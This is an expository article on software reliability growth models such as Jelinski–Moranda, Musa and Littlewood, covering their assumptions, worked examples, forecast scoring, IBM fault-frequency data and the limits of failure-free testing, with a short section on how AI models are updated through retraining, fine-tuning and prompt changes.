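# Software reliability growth models under changing code, and what they imply for AI systems that keep being updated

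## What do software reliability growth models try to predict?

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the times of a program's past failures to predict its future ones, while programmers are still finding and removing the defects that cause them. Reliability here means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The US National Academies apply this definition to both hardware and software. The first models date from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and much of the early work served military projects. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, counts more than a hundred models by the end of the 1990s.

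### Failures, faults and rates

In September 2007 Microsoft confirmed that Excel 2007, the new version of its spreadsheet, displayed 100,000 as the answer to =850*77.1 instead of 65,535. Excel had multiplied correctly. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (2007), a second cell that doubled the first showed 131,070, which is twice the right answer. A former member of the Excel team, in Joel on Software's *Explaining the Excel Bug* (2007), traced the error to the routine that turns stored binary numbers into digits on the screen. A computer cannot store 77.1 exactly, so the product was very slightly different from 65,535, and it was one of only twelve stored numbers that the routine displayed wrongly.

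The 100,000 on the screen is a *failure*, an event at a particular moment in which a system does something its users or its specification count as wrong. The mistake in the display routine is a *fault*, or bug, a defect in a program that causes failures when certain inputs reach it. A fault stays in the code whether or not anyone runs it, and it can produce thousands of failures or none. Someone has to decide what counts as wrong, and Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, conceded that in practice a failure is whatever the operator calls one. A program can also meet its specification and still disappoint its users. Hecht (1977), in *Measurement, Estimation, and Prediction of Software Reliability*, accepted either standard, provided that whoever reports a figure states which one they used.

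A count of failures means little without knowing how much the software was used. The amount of use is the *exposure*, and the expected number of failures per unit of exposure is the *failure rate*, which engineers may quote per hour, per mile or per task. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measured exposure in execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, because software can fail only while it is running. They also suggested building usage meters into products so that customers could report exposure along with failures.

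Failures per hour is an awkward measure for software that rarely has to act, such as the protection software of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something goes wrong in the reactor. The natural measure for such a system is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen request. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example of each measure. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, while the requirement for aircraft flight control is one in a billion per flight hour. Excel's reliability could be measured either way, as failures per hour of spreadsheet work or as the chance that the next formula shows a wrong number.

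Both numbers depend on how people use the program. A system's *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions it meets, and how often each occurs. David Gainer of Microsoft played down the Excel fault by pointing out that twelve of the roughly 9.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> numbers Excel can store trigger it. That works out to about one failure in 770 quadrillion results if every stored number is equally likely to come up. But people fill spreadsheets with prices and quantities such as 77.1 and 850, and BetaNews noted that somebody had already run into the problem.

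An earlier dispute, over a chip rather than a program, illustrates the same point with figures. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor had a fault in its division circuits. According to IBM (1994), Intel assumed that all possible numbers were equally likely and that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and so expected an error about once in 27,000 years. Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* reported that IBM simulated more typical calculations and arrived at one error every 24 days. The profile accounts for a factor of 90 in that gap, since Intel put the chance of an error at one in 9 billion divisions and IBM at one in 100 million. The rest comes from the number of divisions performed, since an error every 24 days at IBM's odds implies about four million divisions a day, compared with Intel's 1,000. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist quoted in Stanford University's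 *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, found error rates from one in 40 billion operations to one in a few thousand, depending on the application.

### Why software fails at a rate without wearing out

The idea of a failure rate for software met resistance at first. Norman Schneidewind, who began working on the subject for the US Navy in 1971, told Cusick that contractors used to insist their software did not fail. He also said that some engineers considered software reliability a contradiction in terms because software does not wear out.

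The engineers were right that software doesn't wear out. Metal fatigues and insulation cracks, but a program that nobody edits stays the same. Its faults are also deterministic. Typing =850*77.1 into an unrepaired copy of Excel 2007 gives 100,000 every time, but nobody can predict when a user will next type it. Littlewood therefore locates the uncertainty in the arrival of inputs that trigger a fault. Richards had given the same account in 1974, arguing that different inputs send a program down different paths, some of which contain bugs, and that failures occur haphazardly because users choose inputs more or less haphazardly.

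Individual software failures are unpredictable, but their average rate can still be steady. Musa and Ackerman compare them to calls arriving at a telephone switchboard. No operator knows when the next call will come, but the number per hour is regular enough to plan staffing around. A Poisson process can describe both. As long as a program's code and operational profile don't change, the program has a definite failure rate, which anyone can estimate by running it and counting failures.

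Engineers settle for predicting an average because a program has too many possible inputs for them to find every fault by testing. Richards cites an estimate by Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda, who built one of the first models, that an average-sized program has more than 10<sup>23</sup> possible combinations of inputs. Trying them all would take over 10<sup>14</sup> seconds of computer time, or about three million years. Schneidewind made the point more philosophically to Cusick, saying that people need probability only because they don't know everything, and nobody knows everything about a large program.

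A failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular use. Hecht noted that the measured reliability of unchanged software can get worse because the data, the load or the surrounding equipment has changed. Sailors told Schneidewind in 1971 that their system's software became "tired" when it had too many targets to track, though its code had not changed. Cusick prefers to call this a loss of performance under load.

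### Who needed the forecasts

According to Cusick, two speakers at a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering complained that a customer had to buy a program "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". G. R. Hudson had written what was probably the first reliability model in 1967, but it stayed in a company memo. The models that other engineers adopted came in 1971, when Jelinski and Moranda were working for the US Navy on the Naval Tactical Data System, the shipboard system that Schneidewind's sailors complained about.

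The Navy had to decide whether to accept programs that contractors delivered. Schneidewind (1972), in *An approach to software reliability prediction and quality control*, proposed that the buyer set a reliability requirement in advance and test against it in stages. In his example, the program must run for 100 hours with no more than one failure of a given severity, but it fails three times. The tester then uses these results to calculate what further evidence would raise the predicted reliability to the requirement, perhaps another 200 hours without any failure. Once the program qualifies, the last prediction becomes the forecast of its reliability at sea. Richards, who wrote for the Navy's test and evaluation force in the Pacific, had in mind a command system that crashes while tracking enemy units, and wanted an estimate good enough to decide when to give users access to the software.

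John Musa approached the question as a developer, having spent some 15 years at Bell Laboratories on an anti-missile project. He told Cusick that the state of the art there had been "basically guessing when the software would be ready". As far as he knew, he was the first to use a model to manage an industrial project while it was still running. A manufacturer can lose money by stopping the tests too late or too early. Testing may take more than a third of development time, as van Pul observed in *Statistical Analysis of Software Reliability Models* (1993), and a competitor may release the same product in the meantime. If testing stops too early, the product may be unreliable, which hurts sales and damages the manufacturer's reputation.

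In a worked example by Musa and Ackerman, a program had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time. From the timing of those failures, their model estimated that about 105 failures would appear if testing went on forever, and that the current rate was about 0.85 failures per hour. The program would reach its release target after about five more hours of testing, with about five more failures to repair along the way. To be 95 percent sure, the manager had to allow for ten hours and 14 failures. The manager could still turn this forecast into a calendar date. The estimated rate also indicates how many failures to expect in service, and therefore how much repairs and warranty claims will cost. Musa and Ackerman recommended choosing the target that minimizes the combined cost of testing and later failures.

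### Growth, and the version in hand

"Reliability growth" means that the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, applies the term to cases where programmers correct bugs without introducing new ones. He names two things worth predicting from the failure record: how many failures will occur over some future period, and what the failure rate will be after a given amount of further debugging. In Littlewood's data from a command and control system, the estimated average wait for the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, and 1,054 seconds after 130 failures and 74,364 seconds. Failures had fallen from about twelve an hour to between three and four, less than a fourfold improvement for nearly twelve times as much testing. The competing models differ largely in the formula they use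 for that slowing.

Each repair creates a new *version*, meaning one fixed state of a program, so those 130 failures came from a series of versions. The decision to release concerns only the latest, which may have hardly any record of its own. Hecht held that a measured figure applies only to the software as it stood during the measurement. A growth model assumes that the trend continues into the latest version. Littlewood points out that this requires trusting that the very last fix did not make things worse. Larger changes carry the same danger. Excel's display fault apparently came in when Microsoft changed the calculation logic for the 2007 release, according to eWeek's *Microsoft reports calculation issue with Excel 2007*, so correct arithmetic in earlier versions could not have revealed it. Engineers call this a *regression*, meaning that a later version gets wrong something an earlier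 version handled correctly.

Developers of AI models replace them with new versions every few weeks or months, and an "update" can mean quite different things. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, computes its answers from billions of stored numbers called weights, which training adjusts. When a developer retrains a model from scratch, it starts with new weights, often with new data and a new design, and the result may share little with the old model except its name. Further training adjusts the existing weights using additional examples or feedback, for instance to make the model better at programming or more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

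An update can also leave the model's weights unchanged. Many products give the model instructions on how to behave before each conversation, and the developer can rewrite these in an afternoon. The developer can also change the software around the model, such as the search engine it can use, the filter that blocks certain answers, or the program that lets it run commands on a computer. Users may not notice these changes, since the product often keeps its name. But each change makes a new version, because the same request can now produce a different result.

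## How do the Jelinski–Moranda and Musa models work?

The classical models describe one program whose code changes only when programmers repair a fault that has caused a failure, which is a much simpler case than a retrained language model. Jelinski and Moranda published their model in 1972, and according to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002), Shooman developed it independently that year. Many later models restate it or relax one of its assumptions.

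### A program with 100 equal faults

Suppose a program starts with N faults, and each causes failures at the same average rate of φ (phi) per hour until someone repairs it. Inputs reach a fault at random times, so the chance that a particular fault causes no failure for t hours is e<sup>−φt</sup>. If k faults remain and act independently, the chance that none of them causes a failure in that time is the product of k such terms, e<sup>−kφt</sup>. The wait for the next failure therefore follows an exponential distribution with rate kφ and averages 1/(kφ) hours. This distribution is memoryless, so the expected wait is the same whether the program has just been switched on or has just run for ten hours without failing.

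When a failure comes, the programmers instantly remove the fault responsible and introduce no new one. Before the i-th failure they have removed i − 1 faults, which leaves N − i + 1, so the failure rate at that point is

φ(N − i + 1).

A hypothetical program with N = 100 faults, each adding φ = 0.002 failures per hour, starts with a failure rate of 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 per hour, or an average of one failure every five hours. After 60 repairs, 40 faults remain, the rate is 0.08, and the average wait is 12.5 hours. After 90 repairs, the rate is 0.02 and the average wait is 50 hours. The rate stays constant between failures and drops by 0.002 at each repair, so its plot against time looks like a staircase.

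In this model, each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, but repairs come more and more slowly because fewer faults are left to cause failures. On average, the first 60 failures take about 454 hours of running, the next 30 take about 675, and the last ten take about 1,460, including 500 hours for the final fault.

A tester has only the record of failures and has to estimate both N and φ from it, although Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, lists N among the known quantities. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the pair of values that would have made the observed times between failures most probable. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, compare this to drawing a straight line through a graph of failure rate against number of repairs. The line starts at the program's initial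 rate, Nφ, falls by φ with each repair, and reaches zero after N repairs.

The data always come from the early part of that line, so the initial rate is fairly easy to estimate, but N is hard to estimate. If a tester of the invented program got the initial rate right but estimated the slope as 0.0016 instead of 0.002, the estimate of N would be 125 instead of 100. If the waits between failures show no tendency to lengthen, the best-fitting N is infinite. That estimate is reasonable given the data, but the model doesn't suit such a record because it assumes that reliability is growing.

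### Musa's change of clock

Lyu reports that until 1975 all of these models were based on calendar time. Using calendar time, Schneidewind found that the best-fitting curve differed from project to project, and Shooman had to choose a formula for how each project's staffing changed over time. Musa proposed using processor execution time instead.

Counting failures by calendar week can mislead when testing hours vary. Suppose testers run the example program for 10 hours in one week, when its failure rate is 0.08 per hour, and for 40 hours in a later week, when the rate is 0.04. They should expect 0.8 failures in the first week and 1.6 in the second. A weekly chart would show failures doubling even though the failure rate had halved.

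Managers still need dates, so Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, first calculated how much execution time a project needed to reach its reliability goal and then converted that into a schedule. Musa and Ackerman describe using the conversion to see how extra testers or computer time would change the completion date. A weakness of execution time is that it depends on the processor. A machine twice as fast processes twice as many inputs in an hour, so it encounters about twice as many failures with the same code. For AI systems, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, likewise recommend measuring use instead of calendar time, such as by counting calls to an algorithm or miles driven.

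Musa's basic model keeps the straight line of Jelinski and Moranda but smooths out the steps. It has two parameters, the initial failure rate λ<sub>0</sub> and the total number of failures ν<sub>0</sub> that would occur if testing went on forever. After μ failures the rate is

λ<sub>0</sub>(1 − μ/ν<sub>0</sub>).

The failure rate falls linearly with the number of failures so far. It falls exponentially with time, as λ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>0</sub>t/ν<sub>0</sub></sup>, because the failures that prompt repairs become rarer. For the invented program, λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.2 and ν<sub>0</sub> is 100.

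Two formulas then give the amount of testing that remains. Reducing the failure rate from λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>2</sub> takes (ν<sub>0</sub>/λ<sub>0</sub>)(λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>) more failures and (ν<sub>0</sub>/λ<sub>0</sub>) ln(λ<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>2</sub>) more hours. To go from 0.08 to 0.02, the invented program needs 500 × 0.06 = 30 more failures and 500 × ln 4, or about 693, more hours. The staircase version gave 675 hours for the same reduction, and the difference comes from the smoothing.

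Musa also relaxed the assumption that repairs are instant and perfect. If programmers take a while to fix a fault, the tester doesn't count repeats of the same failure. If some repairs fail or introduce new faults, the model can still work as long as the average net number of faults removed per failure stays steady. Pai calls this number the fault reduction factor. If it is 0.9, a program with 100 faults will produce about 111 failures before the faults are gone.

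In 1979 Goel and Okumoto reached the same curve by modelling the number of failures directly. The expected number of failures by time t is

a(1 − e<sup>−bt</sup>),

where a is the expected total and b is the failure rate of each fault. The formula follows from the earlier reasoning. Each fault has a chance of 1 − e<sup>−bt</sup> of having shown itself by time t, and there are about a of them. With a = 100 and b = 0.002, the invented program should have failed 60 times after about 458 hours.

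The Goel–Okumoto model differs from the Jelinski–Moranda model only in treating the number of faults as random, with an average of *a*, instead of fixing it at exactly *N*. The actual count of failures therefore varies more widely around the curve. At 458 hours, a typical deviation from the expected 60 failures would be about eight, compared with about five under Jelinski–Moranda. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that the two models can't be distinguished using a single debugging record, which is normally all there is. Their forecasts can still differ because they are fitted by different procedures.

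### Why later repairs achieve less

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, from 1984, drops the assumption that every repair is worth the same. After μ failures the rate is

λ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−θμ</sup>,

so each failure and repair cuts the rate by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. The expected number of failures by time t is (1/θ) ln(λ<sub>0</sub>θt + 1), a logarithm, which is where the model gets its name.

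If the invented program again starts at 0.2 failures per hour and θ (theta) is 0.02, each repair removes about 2 percent of the remaining rate. The first repair lowers the rate by about 0.004, twice as much as in the basic model. Once the rate has fallen to 0.02, a repair lowers it by only 0.0004, a fifth as much as in the basic model. Reducing the rate from λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>2</sub> now takes (1/θ) ln(λ<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>2</sub>) failures and (1/θ)(1/λ<sub>2</sub> − 1/λ<sub>1</sub>) hours. Going from 0.08 to 0.02 therefore takes 50 × ln 4, or about 69 failures, and 50 × (50 − 12.5) = 1,875 hours.

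| Change in failures per hour | Basic model | Logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.08 | 60 failures, 458 hours | 46 failures, 375 hours |
| 0.08 to 0.02 | 30 failures, 693 hours | 69 failures, 1,875 hours |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 5 failures, 347 hours | 35 failures, 2,500 hours |

The logarithmic model gives the more optimistic forecast at first. After 400 hours of observation, both curves might fit the data tolerably well but give estimates of the remaining work that differ almost threefold. In the basic model the failures run out at 100, whereas in the logarithmic model they never run out, and the failure rate halves with every 35 further failures.

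Later repairs achieve less because faults differ in how often they cause failures, and the frequent ones show up first. Suppose the starting rate of 0.2 came from ten common faults causing 0.011 failures per hour each and 90 rare ones causing 0.001 each. After 100 hours, testers should have found about seven of the common faults but only about nine of the rare ones. Repairing these, about 15 percent of all the faults, would remove 41 percent of the failure rate. The remaining faults are mostly rare, so the next 15 repairs will lower the rate by much less. Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model for programs with a very uneven operational profile, where a fault in a popular feature causes failures all day and a fault in an obscure one may cause none for years.

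Experiments have found faults this unequal. Miller describes work by Nagel, who repeatedly debugged the same programs from the same starting point, 50 times each in the first experiment, to measure each fault's failure rate. The rates formed a roughly geometric sequence, each about the same fraction of the one before. At IBM, Phillips found a different but equally lopsided pattern, in which the number of faults at each failure rate followed an inverse power of the rate. Littlewood and Sofer thought the differences in fault size "may be surprisingly large". They also argued that fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out will make a program look better than it is, a suspicion that can be tested against the forecasting record.

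The equal-faults assumption has a defence. Lyu shows that the exponential curve is a first approximation to the curve for any finite collection of faults, and a good one if the faults' rates don't vary much, but Nagel's rates varied a great deal.

### Littlewood's two models

In Littlewood's model, a program has N faults with different failure rates, each drawn at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Two parameters, α and β, set the distribution's shape and scale, and the average rate per fault is α/β. After t hours, the faults that haven't yet caused a failure are probably those with lower failure rates, and their average rate has dropped to α/(β + t).

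With α = 1 and β = 500, the average fault in the invented program still causes 0.002 failures per hour, but many faults cause failures much less often and a few much more often. After 500 hours about 50 faults should remain, at an average of 0.001 failures per hour each, for a total rate of 0.05. With equal faults only about 37 would remain, but their total rate would be higher, at 0.074. By 2,000 hours the program with unequal faults has the higher rate, 0.008 from about 20 remaining faults, compared with about 0.004 from fewer than two equal faults. In Littlewood's model the estimated rate also falls while the program runs without failing, rather than only in steps, because each hour without a failure is slightly more evidence that the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

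An earlier model by Littlewood and Verrall (1973) treats each repair as producing a new program with its own failure rate, rather than counting faults. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the rate before the i-th failure as a random draw from a gamma distribution with average α/ψ(i), where ψ(i) is a function that grows with i, such as β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>i. The average rate therefore falls with each repair, but the actual rate can rise. For example, a repair might lower the average from 0.08 to 0.078 while the actual rate goes from 0.07 to 0.09 because the fix broke something.

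This is the only classical model considered here in which a single repair can make the program worse. Littlewood and Sofer note that it can also describe a program that is deteriorating overall, for which the Jelinski–Moranda model estimates an infinite number of faults. However, the model no longer explains why the failure rate changes. The function ψ(i) describes a trend across repairs, and users have to assume that the trend will continue.

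### What perfect repair implies

Miller found that most of these models belong to one family. Littlewood's gamma model becomes Jelinski–Moranda as the faults become more alike, and the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model as α approaches zero. Miller proposed naming the family the "J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C Model", after its contributors' initials.

He then asked what all such models must have in common. Suppose that users choose inputs at random from an operational profile that doesn't change, that each fault causes failures independently of the others, and that programmers remove a fault perfectly the first time it causes one. Make no assumption about how many faults there are or how their rates vary. A fault with rate λ<sub>i</sub> is still present at time t with probability e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>t</sup>, so the program's expected failure rate is the sum

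λ<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>1</sub>t</sup> + λ<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>2</sub>t</sup> + λ<sub>3</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>3</sub>t</sup> + …

Each term falls more and more slowly, and the rate at which its fall slows also decreases. The failure rate is a sum of such terms, so it behaves the same way. It is *completely monotone*, which means that its first derivative is negative, its second positive, its third negative, and so on forever.

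Under Miller's conditions, the expected failure rate can never rise, and it can never level off and then start dropping faster. The observed rate will still fluctuate by chance, but a lasting rise means that one of the conditions has failed. Some popular models break this rule by design. Tian lists an "S-shaped" model, meant for projects where testing starts slowly, in which the expected number of failures by time t is N(1 − (1 + bt)e<sup>−bt</sup>). Its failure rate starts at zero and rises until t = 1/b. Perfect repair under steady use cannot produce this pattern, so a record with that shape probably means that testers were still learning the system or developers were still adding code.

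Miller also proved the converse, that virtually any completely monotone curve could be the failure rate of some program. So the assumptions alone give no reason to prefer the logarithmic curve to the exponential one or any other in the family. He and Ariela Sofer developed a method that assumes only that the curve is completely monotone. If the failure rate is now 0.08 per hour and falling by 0.00016 each hour, then in 100 hours it must be between 0.08 and 0.064, the value it would reach if it kept falling at the same pace. The basic model's forecast of about 0.065 is near the bottom of that range. The range widens quickly further ahead, and at 500 hours it runs from zero to 0.08. A narrower long-range forecast requires assuming a particular curve.

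### Where the assumptions are weakest

Failures have turned out to be more independent than one might expect. Lyu cites a study by Musa of 15 projects that found no significant correlations between failures. But Miller mentions NASA experiments in which a program with two faults sometimes failed more often than the two faults considered separately would imply. A fault can also stop a program from reaching the code that contains another fault, so repairing the first exposes the second.

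Keeping use unchanged is harder. Testers tend to work through a program feature by feature, but Tian points out that the usual assumption of independent times between failures implies randomized testing. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a review for the US Navy, Farr (1983) lists a test environment that matches operational use among the major assumptions of many models.

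The table compares the models' assumptions. "Fixed code" means that programmers change the code only to repair faults. All six models assume this, and none has a term for new features.

| Model | Fixed code | Perfect repair | Equal faults | Independent failures | Unchanging use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda (1972) | Yes | Yes, and instant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goel–Okumoto (1979) | Yes | Yes, and instant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
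| Musa basic (1975) | Yes | No, but steady average success | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Musa–Okumoto logarithmic (1984) | Yes | No, but a steady percentage gain | No, later repairs remove less | Yes | Yes |
| Littlewood (1981) | Yes | Yes | No, rates vary at random | Yes | Yes |
| Littlewood–Verrall (1973) | Yes | No, a repair can make things worse | Does not count faults | Yes | Yes |

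## How well did the models predict when a program was only being debugged?

Engineers designed the classical models for debugging, so the models should predict best there. Littlewood and Sofer tested the Jelinski–Moranda model on seventeen failure records that Musa had collected from real projects and published, with failures timed in processor seconds. They considered these the only good records readily available, because companies feared that releasing such data would damage confidence in their products. Simple trend tests suggested that only a few of the seventeen programs were becoming more reliable. Littlewood and Sofer concentrated on those few, which gave the model its best chance.

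They used the model as a project manager would. After each failure, they fitted it to the failures recorded so far, forecast the time until the next one, and then compared the forecast with the actual time.

### A perfect program that kept failing

The record for Musa's System 3 contains 38 failures. The first 12 came within about 34 minutes of running time, and the 25th came 75 minutes after the 24th. The waits had lengthened so quickly that the best-fitting line reached a failure rate of zero after exactly 25 repairs. According to the model, the program had started with 25 faults and now had none, but 13 more failures followed.

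The next failure came 14 minutes later. The refitted model estimated that the program had started with 26 faults, again with none left. Its estimate of the faults remaining was zero after every later failure too, until the record ended at the 38th. One of those 13 unexpected failures came six seconds after the previous one.

Earlier estimates for the same program had been just as unstable. The estimated number of original faults was 19 after ten failures, 55 after eleven, infinite after twelve and 22 after thirteen. In System 40 it was infinite after 53 failures and dropped to 78 after the 54th, which came after an 83-hour wait. A single long wait can move the far end of the fitted line that much. Forman and Singpurwalla had shown in 1977 that testers can trust the estimate only when they have removed nearly all the faults. But testers can't tell when they have reached that point, and in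 System 3 the worst estimates came at the end of the record.

When the waits between failures don't lengthen, the model gives an infinite estimate, and this can happen by chance even in a program that satisfies all the model's assumptions. In the invented program with 100 equal faults, the expected wait grows only from 5 hours for the first failure to 5.5 for the tenth, while individual waits often differ from their average by several hours. A tester would therefore get an infinite estimate after ten failures nearly half the time. More data usually fixes the problem, but in Musa's System 5 it lasted for the first 150 failures.

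The forecasts were also too optimistic in almost every record that Littlewood and Sofer analysed. They first suspected that the cause was maximum likelihood, which relies on one best-fitting pair of values for the number of faults and their failure rate. Their Bayesian version averages over all possible pairs, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. From the 25th failure of System 3 onwards, the estimated chance that the program was perfect was between 20 and 62 percent under the Bayesian version, compared with 100 percent under the original model. The Bayesian forecasts were better than the original ones on every record they tried, but still too optimistic. In the published version of the paper, they concluded that both models "should only be used with great caution".

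Littlewood and Sofer could also check the remaining assumption, that all faults are equal. If early repairs reduce the failure rate more than later ones, a straight line fitted to a longer record will be flatter and start lower. The estimate of the program's initial failure rate should therefore keep falling as testing continues, even though the true initial rate is fixed. On System 3, the estimate was about 26 failures an hour when ten failures had been recorded, and about nine an hour when 38 had been. They saw the same decline in all of Musa's records that they analysed, and knew of no other explanation.

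### How to score a forecast

System 3 is an easy case because any failure shows that a program is not perfect. Most forecasts are harder to judge. Suppose a model predicts an average wait of ten hours until the next failure, and the failure comes after two. Under that forecast, the chance of a failure within two hours was 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 18 percent, so the early failure does little to refute it.

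A tester can record this number, called u, for every failure. If the forecasts are good, the u's spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. If the forecasts are too optimistic, failures come earlier than expected and the u's cluster near zero. A *u-plot* is a graph of the sorted u's, which should lie close to a diagonal line.

On System 3, the Jelinski–Moranda forecasts from the 25th failure onwards all scored zero, because the model assigned zero probability to another failure. The Bayesian version scored better, but all 13 of its u values in that stretch were below one half. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen by chance about once in 8,000 times.

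A u-plot can fail to show that a model is too pessimistic early on and too optimistic later, because the errors cancel. Littlewood and Sofer therefore also checked whether the u's drifted over time. On Musa's System 1, both versions of the model performed well up to about the 90th failure, and a manager who checked the model's record then would have had good reason to trust it. After that, both versions became very optimistic. Musa, who had collected the data personally, knew of no change in the testing that would explain the shift.

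The *prequential likelihood ratio* compares two models by dividing one's score by the other's. Each forecast assigns a probability density to every possible wait, and a model's score is the product of the densities it gave to the waits that occurred. Suppose model A predicts an average wait of ten hours, model B predicts 40, and the failure comes after eight. Model A gave that wait a density of 0.045 and model B gave it 0.020, so the ratio favours A by 2.2 to 1. Ten such failures in a row would make it about 2,600 to 1. Forecasts that jump around lower a model's score, as do forecasts that are consistently too long or too short. A single overconfident forecast can reduce the score to zero. This happened to the Jelinski–Moranda model, which gave a density of zero to the 26th failure of System 3.

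Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, pointed out that different models can give very different forecasts for the same program. They offered users a way to choose a model for each program rather than looking for the best model overall. The thesis behind that paper, Abdel-Ghaly's *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models* (1986), describes ten models for times between failures and analyses 18 records of such times. Accuracy varied so much that no model could be trusted in every case. Abdel-Ghaly scored the finished forecasts because, even with a good model, errors can enter when the user estimates its parameters or turns those estimates into a prediction.

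By 1993 Littlewood thought the problem of choosing a model was largely solved. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommended running many models on the same failure record and gradually learning "which (if any)" to trust.

A model with a steady bias can still be useful. In 1990 Sarah Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed *recalibration*, which uses a model's past u's to correct its next forecast. Suppose the model gave each failure so far a 20 percent chance of coming within a certain time, but 40 percent of them did. The tester then reads 20 percent in the next forecast as 40 percent, and adjusts the other percentages in the same way. The tester can check whether this helps by scoring the corrected forecasts like any others. Recalibration relies on the bias staying much the same, but in System 1 the bias changed after the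 90th failure.

These methods also need data from plenty of failures. If a program has failed only twice, a tester can't tell which model is predicting its failures well.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence that some faults cause failures far more often than others. He analyzed failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and estimated how long, on average, one user would have to run a product before a given fault caused a failure. Littlewood reprints the figures for each product. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, averaged the results and calculated what share of all failures each class of fault would cause.

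| Average use before one fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

If IBM had repaired every fault in the two classes triggered least often, which hold 61.6 percent of the faults, it would have prevented only 2.9 percent of the failures. The two classes triggered most often contain 1.4 percent of the faults but cause 53.7 percent of the failures. The nine products were similar, with 31 to 35 percent of each product's faults in the class triggered least often.

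The times in the table are for a single user. If 5,000 customers ran a product all year, about one of them would run into any given fault of the rarest class. IBM could make such estimates because it charged customers by machine usage. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that include any measure of use.

Cobb and Mills used the figures to argue that testers should choose inputs in proportion to how often users will supply them, because they will then mostly find the faults that matter to users. They calculated that this raises the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to cover every path through the code. For this calculation, they assumed that path-by-path testing finds rare faults as readily as common ones.

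Such unequal faults explain why the command and control system in Littlewood's data improved ever more slowly. Littlewood reports the same diminishing returns in every data set his research centre had analysed. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams for evidence that some large systems stop becoming more reliable after a long history of repairs. By then the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

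### What a run without failures can prove

Even a test with no failures, the best possible result, only puts an upper bound on the probability of failure. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on p. If p were any higher, n uses without a failure would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

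To show with 95 percent confidence that the Sizewell B protection system met its target of one failure in a thousand demands, testers would need to run about 3,000 test demands without a failure, and those demands would have to resemble the ones the reactor would actually make. By the same rule, testing aircraft flight control against its requirement of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

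Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the other direction and asked how long a program will keep working if it has already run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. The answer depends partly on what the observer believed beforehand. If the observer knew nothing, and so treated every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of at least t more hours without a failure is

t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t).

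After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is one in ten. It has an even chance of running another billion hours without a failure only after it has already run a billion.

Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but they also need evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and is willing to test for a thousand hours. The test adds so little that the observer must more or less already believe the program will achieve this before testing starts.

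Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for a single copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure if they ran 10,000 copies.

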